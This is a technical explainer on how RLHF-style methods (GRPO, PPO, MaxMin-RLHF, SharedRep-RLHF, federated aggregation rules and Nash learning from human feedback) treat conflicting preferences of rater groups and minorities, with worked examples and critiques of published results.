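GRPO then applies PPO's clip, and usually adds a KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derive the policy GRPO reaches if training converges, ignoring the clip. They find that GRPO's target differs from PPO's because its penalty behaves like forward KL, although its designers meant to estimate reverse KL, and because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards removes their scale.

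GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters a great deal for narrow majorities. Suppose a prompt has only two answers, each with a fixed score, and the groups are large. The standard deviation is then proportional to the gap between the two scores, so dividing by it cancels the gap, and a 51/49 vote produces the same advantages as a 90/10 vote. Suppose also that the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and that β = 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote. Under their equations, the less popular answer ends up with a probability of about 0.04 per cent after either vote. Under PPO's target at the same β, it would keep 27 per cent after a 51/49 vote. With groups of only two answers, GRPO would leave it with about 2 per cent, whatever the margin.

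When the vote is lopsided, the comparison reverses and GRPO leaves the less popular answer more probability than PPO does, because GRPO's forward penalty is gentler than PPO's exponential. At 90/10, PPO's target at β = 0.04 gives the less popular answer almost no probability. In real groups, scores also vary with length, style and accuracy. This raises the standard deviation, so a small gap between two opinions may have less effect than in this example.

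Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO has the same target as PPO if developers drop the division and switch to the reverse penalty. That would restore the size of the majority's lead, but the policy would still raise the vote odds to the power 1/β. DPO and GRPO can still give different results, as Ali and colleagues found for toxicity. But none of the three methods, when trained on pooled comparisons, is designed to match the vote at the usual settings or to protect the worst-served group.

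### When one answer is correct

Developers often want this concentration because it can remove most of the raters' mistakes, much as a majority vote would. If raters compare a correct and an incorrect answer to a factual question, and each independently picks the correct one 60 per cent of the time, a policy that matched their votes would be wrong in 40 per cent of its replies. PPO with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability would reduce this to 1.7 per cent.

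Slocum and colleagues accept this argument. They say that raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. In their own experiments, quality began to fall as they moved the policy towards matching the votes proportionally, and they suggest that noisy labels could be one reason. Xiao and colleagues likewise want preference matching only for prompts where the response depends on personal opinion.

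Even for questions with one correct answer, some variety is useful. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60 per cent of the preferred samples use one technique and 40 per cent another. If only the less popular technique works, a policy that has dropped it will fail however many attempts it gets. Korbak and colleagues add that a model with a full spread of answers can indicate how uncertain it is, whereas one that has collapsed to a single answer sounds equally confident about everything.

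The argument fails for value conflicts because the votes for the less popular answer aren't mistakes. A developer could still decide that an adviser should always recommend the option with the highest average welfare, and accept the resulting concentration. But the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest fitted reward, which in the three-answer example has lower average welfare than the compromise.

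Standard training also uses the same β for every prompt. A β small enough to override careless labels on arithmetic will also remove the view of a 40 per cent minority on car-free streets from the model's answers. Setting β separately for each kind of prompt would help, but only if the developer knew which disagreements were errors.

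## Training a reward for each group and combining them

A developer who knows which rater made each judgement can sort the raters into groups, by recorded characteristics or by how they choose, and fit a separate reward model to each group instead of pooling everyone's choices. PPO still needs one number per answer, so the developer also has to choose a rule for combining the groups' scores, whereas pooling applies a rule the developer doesn't choose.

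### The same values under different rules

Suppose 60 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0, the other 40 per cent value B at 1 and A at 0, and everyone values a compromise answer C at 0.55.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average over people | Average over groups | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
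| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Averaging over people selects A, the majority's favourite. A max–min objective selects the compromise, and averaging over the two groups does too, because it gives the minority half of the weight instead of 40 per cent. In some of the experiments below, "average" means the average over groups, which already favours small groups.

A policy can also mix its answers. If C were worth only 0.45 to each group, giving A half the time and B half the time would be worth 0.5 to each group on average, so the mixture would win under max–min. This holds if the developer averages each group's reward over the answers before taking the minimum. If they take the minimum separately for each answer, A and B both score 0, and C wins even if it is worth only 0.1.

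Max–min training, when the minimum is over each group's average, gives the same policy as PPO on some weighted average of the groups' rewards. The weights depend on how hard each group is to satisfy, not on its size. They are equal in this example, so the combined rewards are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.55 for C. If β is 0.02 and the reference policy makes the three answers equally likely, the trained policy gives C 86 per cent of the time and A and B 7 per cent each. If the rewards were averaged over people instead, it would give A 92 per cent of the time. One score per answer can therefore protect a minority if the developer builds it from separate group scores instead of fitting it to pooled comparisons.

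### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. It starts from the fact that the pooled vote is an average of the groups' votes, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplies. Suppose the 60 per cent group chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time and the 40 per cent group does so 10 per cent of the time. The pooled vote for A is 58 per cent, which is 48 points away from the minority's vote. With two groups this distance is always

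(1 − the group's share) × the distance between the two groups' votes,

or 0.6 × 80 points here.

The proof then carries this distance through the rest of training. If two sets of vote shares differ, the reward models that produce them must differ by some minimum amount, and so must the policies that maximise those rewards. The result is a lower bound on the alignment gap, which is how much better a group would do, by its own reward and after the KL penalty, with a policy trained only for that group:

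alignment gap ≥ λ × ε × (1 − share) / (64 × β² × L × D²).

With two groups, ε is the distance between their votes. With more than two, ε is the group's distance from some other group, minus the largest distance between that other group and any of the remaining groups. D is the upper limit on the size of the features that the reward model uses, λ measures how well the available answers cover every combination of features, and L is one divided by the lowest probability that a policy may give any answer.

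The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, and a group that stands out enough for ε to be positive. It also assumes that one Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the pooled votes exactly. This assumption usually fails when the votes come from a mixture of groups, even if each group fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

The printed proof also has two errors. It fails to square ε × (1 − share), and correcting this makes the bound smaller. It leaves out the constant Z that makes a policy's probabilities add up to 1. Without Z, adding 5 to all of a group's rewards seems to create an alignment gap, even though the best policy stays the same.

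The main conclusion survives, because the formula for PPO's best policy gives the gap exactly:

alignment gap = β × KL(pooled policy ‖ the group's own best policy).

This is above zero whenever the two policies differ. In the example with a 58 per cent pooled vote, if β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the pooled policy gives A 96 per cent of the time. If the minority's reward for A is 0, the minority's objective is 0.03 under the pooled policy and 2.13 under its own best policy.

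"Impossibility" is still a strong word for this result, because no single policy can be best for two groups that want opposite things, however many reward models the developer fits. The max–min policy also has an alignment gap, since C is worth 0.55 to people who could have had an option worth 1. The theorem therefore shows that pooling harms a group with unusual preferences, but it doesn't show that separate rewards reduce that harm. We also learn little from it about group size, because the factor (1 − share) rises only from 0.6 to 0.99 as a minority shrinks from 40 per cent of the data to 1 per cent.

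### Finding the groups and training for the worst-served one

Developers often don't know the groups in advance, so Chakraborty and colleagues find them with a version of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that makes all of that rater's choices most probable, then refits each model to the comparisons from its assigned raters. It repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

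This requires several comparisons from each rater. Suppose one group's reward model gives a response a 60 per cent chance of being chosen, and the other group's gives it 40 per cent. One comparison then identifies a rater's group correctly 60 per cent of the time, and eleven such comparisons do so 75 per cent of the time.

In each round of PPO, the algorithm scores the current policy's answers with every group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest average reward, and updates the policy using only that group's reward and the KL penalty. A different group may have the lowest average in the next round.

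In the 60/40 example, alternating between the groups leads to the compromise, C. If the policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time, the average reward is 0.517 for both groups. An update for the majority then gives A an advantage of +0.483, B −0.517 and C +0.033. An update for the minority swaps the values for A and B. Over both updates, the advantages add up to −0.033 each for A and B and +0.067 for C, so C gains probability.

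Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. In 80 per cent of the data the preferred review was the more positive one, and in the other 20 per cent it was the shorter one. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max–min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. But a review can easily be both, so the experiment tested compatible preferences more than conflicting values.

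Their larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposite instructions. In one of these pairs, one group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student could. GPT-4 simulated all the raters. When the groups in this pair were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70.4 per cent of the second group's choices. This fell to 48.8 per cent, worse than guessing, when the first group was twice as large, and to 42 per cent when it was ten times as large.

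They then trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4 compare each one with the original Tulu2-7B, using each group's instructions to judge. The table shows the trained policy's win rate for the first group, then the second. In the ten-to-one column, the second group is the minority.

| Groups | One reward, 10:1 data | One reward, 1:1 data | Max–min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / PhD-level | 55.1 / 45.1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
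| Concise / informative | 54.0 / 46.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 56.0 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

When majority raters outnumbered minority raters ten to one, training on a single reward left the minority worse off than the original model did. Max–min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without making the majority worse off. However, the max–min models seem to have been trained on equal numbers of raters from both groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on equal groups. In that comparison, the minority group from the ten-to-one case gained 2 to 8 points. There were only 50 test prompts, so with one comparison per prompt, each win rate would have a standard error of about 7 points.

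Both groups also preferred the same trained policy to the original, even though they had opposite instructions, so some of the improvement was probably in general quality. The experiment is good evidence that a pooled reward fails an outnumbered group, but weaker evidence that max–min training solves the problem.

### When a group has little data

Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20 per cent before it served both groups about equally well. A 20 per cent minority supplies 2,000 of every 10,000 comparisons, while a 1 per cent minority supplies 100. The error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of its data, so it would be about 4.5 times larger for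 the 1 per cent minority.

Pooling reduces this random error but introduces a bias towards the majority. Suppose 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority each choose once between A and B, and 60 per cent of the majority group as a whole favours A. A developer wants to estimate what share of the minority group favours A. The table shows the typical error of each method.

| True support for A in the minority | Using only its 10 votes | Using all 100 votes |
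|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 points | 10 points |
| 30% | 14 points | 27 points |

Pooling the two groups' votes gives a better estimate even of the minority's own view if the minority is fairly similar to the majority. If it is very different, the developer should keep the groups separate, even with only 10 votes from the minority.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove a general version of this trade-off for clustering. One term in their bound on the total loss grows with the number of clusters, because each cluster has less data. Another measures how much people differ from the rest of their cluster, which more clusters can reduce. The best number of clusters therefore depends on how much data each person supplies and how much people differ.

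A developer can also share part of the reward model between groups. In the approach that Park and colleagues analyse, the model learns a short list of features from everyone's comparisons, and each person has their own weights on those features. Suppose there are 1,000 people and the language model represents each answer with 4,096 numbers. A separate linear reward for each person would take about 4.1 million weights in total. With 10 shared features, the model needs 40,960 weights to compute the features and 10 more for each person, or 50,960 in total.

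SharedRep-RLHF applies this idea to groups. Each group's reward weights are

θ(group) = B × w(group),

where the columns of B are traits learned from everybody's comparisons and w(group) says how much of each trait the group wants. Mukherjee and colleagues then train for the worst-served group, as in MaxMin-RLHF. They tested the method on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue, and report win rates up to 20 per cent higher than MaxMin-RLHF's. That figure is the best case, not a typical gain.

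Sharing will probably help less when a minority is very small and very different, because the entries of w(group) can't be negative and must add up to 1. If most people want less car access and 1 per cent want more, w(group) can't represent the minority with a negative weight on the majority's trait, so B has to contain something closer to what the minority wants. Almost all the evidence for that comes from the minority's own 100 comparisons. Sharing still helps with preferences the minority has in common with others, such as wanting clear answers.

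Park and colleagues' guarantees have a similar limitation. They assume that people's weights are spread fairly evenly over all the shared features, so the data contain plenty of information about each one. This assumption fits poorly when a feature matters only to a tiny community.

### Average, minimum and adaptive rules under PPO

Two studies from the University of California, Irvine compare rules for combining the groups' rewards, using PPO in a federated setting. Each group keeps its data to itself and sends only scores to a central server, which combines them and updates the policy. The groups are countries in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys or, in part of the later study, demographic groups in the United States. The policy reads a survey question and either gives a probability for each response or ranks the responses. The closer its output is to a group's opinions, the higher its reward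 from that group.

The "average" in both studies gives every group equal weight, whatever its population. The "minimum" and "maximum" rules take the lowest or highest group score for each answer separately. The studies also introduce an adaptive rule, which gives more weight to groups that have scored badly so far:

weight(group) is proportional to exp((1 − past score) / 0.1).

If two groups have past scores of 0.8 and 0.9, their weights are 73 and 27 per cent respectively. The rule puts these weights into an exponential formula, but the weights are small enough that the result is close to a weighted average.

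The studies measure fairness with an index that is

1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the groups' scores / their mean)²)

for each question, averaged over questions. It equals 1 when all groups have the same score, even if that score is terrible. It also changes slowly, since scores of 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.96.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model. The table shows their results for ranking responses, scored from 0 to 1, with the most credit for placing the top response correctly.

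| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

In Srewa and colleagues' table, the plain average did best for the worst-served group, although they write that the adaptive rule did. The minimum rule, which is supposed to protect that group, did worst on all three measures.

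When the policy predicted probabilities instead, the rules were often nearly tied. With a reward based on the distance between the predicted and actual opinions, the worst group's distance was 0.06 under the adaptive, average and minimum rules and 0.07 under the maximum rule. This is expected, because the adaptive rule switches to a plain average once the fairness index reaches 0.9, and on this measure the index was already 0.98 before PPO began.

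*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) raises that threshold to 0.99 and smooths each group's past score over time. The paper tests three models with 0.6 billion to 3 billion parameters. Each cell below gives the average score, the worst group's score and the fairness index.

| Survey, task and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule (APPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, probabilities, Gemma | 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.84 / 1.00 |
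| World, probabilities, Qwen | 0.73 / 0.71 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.79 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 1.00 |
| World, ranking, Gemma | 0.47 / 0.36 / 0.85 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.87 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.89 |
| US, ranking, Gemma | 0.52 / 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.31 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.32 / 0.71 |
| US, ranking, Llama | 0.48 / 0.27 / 0.65 | 0.43 / 0.29 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.29 / 0.72 |

The headline 28 per cent improvement for the worst-served group over plain averaging comes from Gemma's rankings on the world survey. APPA did best for that group on every model in the world survey. But when Gemma and Qwen ranked responses in the US survey, where the fairness index was lowest, the worst-served group did slightly better before PPO than after it under any of the three rules. APPA also isn't always best on average. When Qwen predicted probabilities for the US survey, the minimum rule averaged 0.82 and APPA 0.78.

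These experiments support adjusting the weights gradually instead of training for one group at a time, but they are less informative about value conflicts in a chatbot's answers. A model called PluralLLM predicted each group's opinions, and its predictions were both the reward and the standard for the final test, so no people judged the results. The policy also forecast survey responses instead of giving advice that people might want or reject.

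### Who counts as worst off

Max–min training has to compare one group's reward with another's, but Bradley–Terry rewards don't support that comparison. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change how well they fit the group's preference data, even if the constant differs between prompts.

Subtracting a constant from one group's rewards can change the trained policy completely. If the developer subtracts 0.5 from every reward of the 40 per cent group in the 60/40 example, that group's predicted choices stay the same, but it looks worse off. With no KL penalty, the max–min policy then gives B half the time and C half the time, instead of always giving C. The majority's true average value falls from 0.55 to 0.275, and the minority's rises to 0.775. If the developer subtracts 1 instead, the policy always gives B.

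Averaging avoids this problem because adding a constant to one group's rewards raises the average for every answer equally. But the average still depends on the scale of the rewards, which depends on how consistently people choose. If the minority's raters choose more consistently, their fitted reward gaps will be larger even if they don't care more. Doubling the minority's rewards in the example raises B's average over people to 0.8, ahead of C at 0.77 and A at 0.6.

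One way to remove the constant is to measure each group's improvement over a baseline. When Park and colleagues train a policy for each person, they subtract that person's average reward under a reference distribution of answers. In max–min training, however, this can preserve an unfair starting point. Suppose the reference policy gives A 60 per cent of the time, C 30 per cent and B 10 per cent. Its average reward is 0.765 for the majority and 0.265 for the minority. The policy with the best minimum improvement gives A half the time and C half the time, which raises each group's average reward by 0.01 and leaves the difference between them at 0.5.

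A developer could instead measure how far each group falls short of its own best policy, which is the alignment gap from the theorem. In the example, this again picks C, which leaves both groups 0.45 short. But a group with one unusually good option would then look worse off than a group whose options are all mediocre. A developer could also rescale each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but this treats a group that barely cares about the question as if it cared as much as everyone else. The federated studies avoid arbitrary constants by scoring every group on the same 0-to-1 measure, but it measures how accurately the policy matches opinions, not how much the outcome matters to anyone.

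These methods make the groups' rewards comparable only by assuming a definition of equal treatment. The developer has to choose that definition before training, because collecting more of the usual preference comparisons can't determine it.

If two groups are almost equally badly off, a small estimation error can make max–min training favour the wrong one. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the extra data the max–min objective needs grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest gap between groups on the measure that identifies the worst-served one, so halving that gap requires about 16 times as much extra data.

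### Tiny groups and divided groups

Max–min does not weight groups by size, so a very small group can decide the outcome for everybody. Suppose 99 per cent of people value answer F at 1 and G at 0.2, while 1 per cent value F at 0.1 and G at 0.2. Max–min selects G, which raises the value for the 1 per cent by 0.1 and lowers it for everyone else by 0.8.

Rules between the average and the minimum can limit this. Park and colleagues propose a family of them, which *APPA* states as

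combined reward = (1/α) × log(average of exp(α × reward)).

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average, and as α goes to negative infinity, it approaches the minimum. If the average is over people, the compromise C scores higher than A in the 60/40 example once α is below about −0.41, but G scores higher than F only once α is below about −46. With α at −5, the developer would choose the compromise in the 60/40 case without letting 1 per cent of people impose a large loss on the rest.

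This protection disappears if the formula averages over groups instead of people, because the 1 per cent then counts as half the population. The groups' rewards must also be comparable, because adding a constant to one group's scores still changes the result. Setting a minimum group size is simpler, but it gives no protection to people in smaller groups, who may need it most.

Group rewards can also hide disagreement within a group. Suppose the 40 per cent group in the example contains 30 people who want B and 10 who want something else. Its reward model will mostly learn to favour B over what the other 10 want. The low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups suggests that this is likely to be common when developers group people by gender, ethnicity or politics.

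Clustering people by their choices instead of who they are should produce groups that agree more. But the EM algorithm assigns each person to one group for all prompts, and a cyclist who sides with the majority on car-free streets may be in a small minority on immigration or religion. More clusters would capture more of these combinations but leave less data for each cluster. In the extreme case, each person has their own reward model, and the models have to rely on what people have in common to make up for how little data each person provides.

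## Optimising against pairwise votes instead of a single score

Pooled and max–min training both give PPO one number per answer. A developer can instead train the policy directly on votes between pairs of answers. The difference is easiest to see when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank three answers as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
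|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the preferences form a majority cycle. This can happen even when each person's own ranking is consistent. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the reward model scores all three equally, and the best policy under PPO's objective is the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, the trained policy does the same, although two-thirds of people prefer C to A.

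An exact tie is also easily broken. If the groups make up 34, 33 and 33 per cent of raters, A scores 0.013 above B, and B scores 0.013 above C. With β at 0.02 and a reference policy that makes the answers equally likely, PPO's target gives A 56 per cent, B 29 per cent and C 15 per cent. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, point out that random variation in training can also break a tie by pushing one answer's reward slightly above the others.

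### Maximal lotteries

The margin of A over B is the share of people who prefer A minus the share who prefer B, or

M(A, B) = P(A, B) − P(B, A).

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the answers. If one answer is drawn from it and another from any other distribution, the first answer's average margin over the second is never negative. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and credit Peter Fishburn with developing it in the 1980s.

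The cycle works like rock, paper, scissors. Anyone who always plays rock loses to paper, and the only safe strategy is to play each option a third of the time. The maximal lottery likewise gives A, B and C a third each. In any cycle of three answers, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a small change in the population changes the lottery only slightly. For example, groups of 34, 33 and 33 per cent lead to probabilities of 34, 32 and 34 per cent.

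An answer that beats every other answer in pairwise majority votes is called the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. Adding irrelevant answers can't displace it, whereas adding F to D and E changed the winner under Borda's rule. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite Brandl and Brandt's proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets the main conditions of Arrow's theorem when those conditions are restated for probabilities.

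Exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, because they share the probability that the original would have had. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change it. If 51 per cent of people prefer a paraphrase of A to A and otherwise treat the two alike, the paraphrase gets all of A's probability. This is harmless only if both answers express the same opinion.

### Training through self-play

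Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so a developer has to approximate the maximal lottery by training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) does this in two stages. The first is to train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer. This model can start as a language model that is asked which answer is better, and then learn from human comparisons. Because it reads both answers together, it can predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is impossible to express by giving each answer a single score.

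The preference model also depends less on which answers people compared. Adding other answers can change A's Bradley–Terry score, but it doesn't change the share of people who prefer A to B. The preference model still needs enough comparisons of similar answers to predict that share well.

The second stage, called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), looks for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

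choose π to maximise the minimum, over all rival policies, of P(π beats rival).

Here P(π beats rival) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from the rival. A policy that solves this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that without a KL penalty, this objective gives a maximal lottery.

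A KL penalty discourages both players from moving away from the reference policy and makes the equilibrium unique. In the cycle, if the reference policy gives the three answers probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent and β is 0.02, the equilibrium probabilities are about 35, 25 and 40 per cent. The reference policy still influences the result, but much less than under PPO, which would leave the probabilities unchanged.

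One training step works as follows. The current policy writes an answer y to a prompt, and a rival policy writes another answer, y′. The preference model estimates the chance that people prefer y. The reward for y is then

P(y beats y′) − ½ − β × log(π(y) / ref(y)),

and the update raises or lowers the probability of y in proportion to this reward. Subtracting ½ replaces PPO's critic, because a policy playing against itself wins half the time on average.

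In PPO, the reward model gives a response y the same score throughout training, whereas in NLHF the reward for y depends on what the rival writes, which changes as the policy learns. Suppose the policy currently gives A 60 per cent of the time and B and C 20 per cent each, and plays against itself. C wins 57 per cent of votes against this policy, A wins 50 per cent and B wins 43 per cent, so training makes C more likely. Once C is common, B wins more often, because B beats C.

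A fixed rival would remove this feedback, because each answer's win rate against it would be a single fixed number, much like a Borda score. Comparing each new answer with an anchor answer, as in Beam's training, is therefore not enough to produce NLHF, which also needs the rival to adapt.

Adaptation can make training run in circles, with C replacing A, B replacing C and A replacing B. Munos and colleagues address this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the rival is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

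rival(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1−m) × ref(y)^m.

At m = 0 the policy plays against itself, and at m = 1 it plays against the fixed reference policy. In the theoretical version, m is the learning rate multiplied by β, so it shrinks as training goes on. Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

8 / (β² × (T + 1)).

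Earlier algorithms often guaranteed only that the average of all past policies would approach the equilibrium, which is awkward for a language model because each past policy takes a lot of memory. However, the guarantee weakens when β is small. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds of training at β = 0.1 and about 200,000 at β = 0.02. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm knows every vote share and can set each answer's probability separately, neither of which holds for a neural network.

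### Results so far

Munos and colleagues tested a neural-network version on summaries of Reddit posts, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The table shows how often PaLM 2 preferred each model's summaries to those of a model trained with standard RLHF.

| Rival used in training | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| The current policy itself (m = 0) | 48.9% |
| Mixture, m = 0.125 | 59.8% |
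| Mixture, m = 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Mixture, m = 0.75 | 28.4% |
| The fixed reference policy (m = 1) | 14.8% |

Light mixing worked best, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) offers a possible reason. Training a policy towards an equilibrium may make it less specific to its training data, but keeping the opposing policy's answers close to that data may also help.

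The 59.8 per cent doesn't show that NLHF is better than RLHF. Munos and colleagues say that a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of the two learned models, and that they didn't tune the settings of each method. The experiment also used one AI judge in place of a divided population, so it shows that this kind of training can work on a language model, but it doesn't show how the training handles disagreement between people.

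Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that, in controlled tests with conflicting preferences, their approach followed the majority, handled cyclic preferences and resisted irrelevant alternatives more robustly than standard RLHF. The theory predicts these properties, but following the majority is a different goal from serving a minority.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with the first version of this learning problem, and Ye and colleagues with extending it to learning from a fixed dataset. Munos and colleagues describe a version by Shani and colleagues for multi-turn conversations. Its speed depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives any answer, which is extremely small for a language model. In their June 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues say that several recent training methods use the same template, in which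 a policy competes with answers from its own earlier versions.

### How much average welfare a method can lose

Distortion measures how much average welfare a method can lose because votes don't record how strongly people feel. It is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method delivers, calculated for the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average welfare.

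Gölz and colleagues calculate distortion on the assumption that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability

σ(η × (value of A − value of B)).

The choice sharpness η says how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited raters. NLHF achieves exactly this figure. The table compares it with RLHF when no KL penalty or limit holds the policy back.

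| η | Chance of picking an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Best possible guarantee, and NLHF | RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.0 to 25 |

Gölz and colleagues prove only that RLHF's distortion lies between about η and the order of η². They suggest 4.6 as a plausible value of η, because people would then pick the worst possible answer over the best in 1 per cent of cases. At that value, NLHF's distortion would be about 2.34.

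The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because only the randomness in their choices gives information about how strongly they feel.

The proof that every method can lose this much uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose η is 5 and there are hundreds of possible answers. A minority of 4.8 per cent values one answer at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 95.2 per cent value that answer at 0 and the rest at 0.02. The minority votes for its answer almost every time, and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than chance. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits the vote 50 to 50.

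The minority's answer has an average welfare of 0.048, compared with 0.019 for any other, but it can't be identified from the votes. Any method will therefore miss it in some version of this population, which lowers average welfare by a factor of about 2.5.

Asking each person twice could reveal the special answer, because the same people would keep choosing it. But the developer would also need a method that selects it. Gölz and colleagues change the example slightly so that the special answer narrowly loses every majority vote. They prove that the same bound applies to any method that gives such an answer at most an equal share of the probability, even with several comparisons per person. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries are both such methods.

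### Why NLHF reaches the best guarantee

The proof for NLHF replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Between a value difference of −1 and 1, the curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is η/4. For a disadvantage of any size up to 1, the loss of votes is at least as large as on a straight line from the middle of the curve to its end. At η = 5 this gives

P(A, B) − ½ ≤ 1.25 × (average value of A) − 0.493 × (average value of B).

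The same inequality holds for policies, which are mixtures of answers. By definition, the NLHF policy wins at least half of the votes against every rival, including the policy with the highest average welfare. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so

0 ≤ 1.25 × (welfare under NLHF) − 0.493 × (best possible welfare).

The best possible welfare is therefore at most 1.25 / 0.493, or 2.53, times the welfare under NLHF.

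The result holds for any reference policy and any way of choosing which answers people compare. It also holds with a KL limit or penalty, as long as the NLHF policy is compared with the best policy that stays at least as close to the reference policy.

RLHF has a weaker guarantee because a Borda score compares an answer with the alternatives in the dataset rather than directly with the best one. The proof therefore has to use the straight-line inequality twice, once for the answer RLHF chooses and once for the best answer, which squares the factor of 2.53 and gives 6.4.

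### Bad cases for RLHF

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Take η = 5 and three answers with the following values.

| Answer | Value to 97% of people | Value to the other 3% | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

T easily beats both R and S, but S wins 3.6 per cent of votes against T and R only 3.2 per cent, because almost everyone in the minority votes for S. In a direct vote between R and S, 71 per cent choose R. If T appears in the comparison data 200 times as often as R or S, the comparisons with T determine the scores, and the reward model ranks S above R.

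This would do no harm if the policy could move to T. But suppose the reference policy gives R and S half the time each and almost never gives T. A KL limit of 0.69 then lets the policy drop either R or S completely, but keeps T rare. RLHF moves the policy almost entirely to S, which gives an average welfare of 0.03, whereas R would have given 0.19, or 6.5 times as much.

In a similar example at η = 10, where R is worth 0.1 to the majority and the minority is 0.02 per cent, RLHF's choice gives 1/500 of the average utility that R would. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow exponentially with η. NLHF avoids the mistake because R beats S in a direct vote. In the earlier example, the 97 per cent are the ones worse off under RLHF, so low distortion does not show that a method protects minorities.

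RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any given η if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each comparison independently. This holds even when the KL limit doesn't restrict the policy. The proof builds a chain of answers for three equal groups. Everyone values the first answer at 0.33, while one group values the second at 0 and the other two value it at 0.49. At η = 5, the second answer beats the first with 51 per cent of the vote, although average welfare falls slightly.

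Each later answer takes everything from the group that currently has the most and gives each of the other groups a little under half of that amount. If people almost always compare consecutive answers, average welfare falls towards zero along the chain but the rewards rise at every step, so RLHF picks the last answer.

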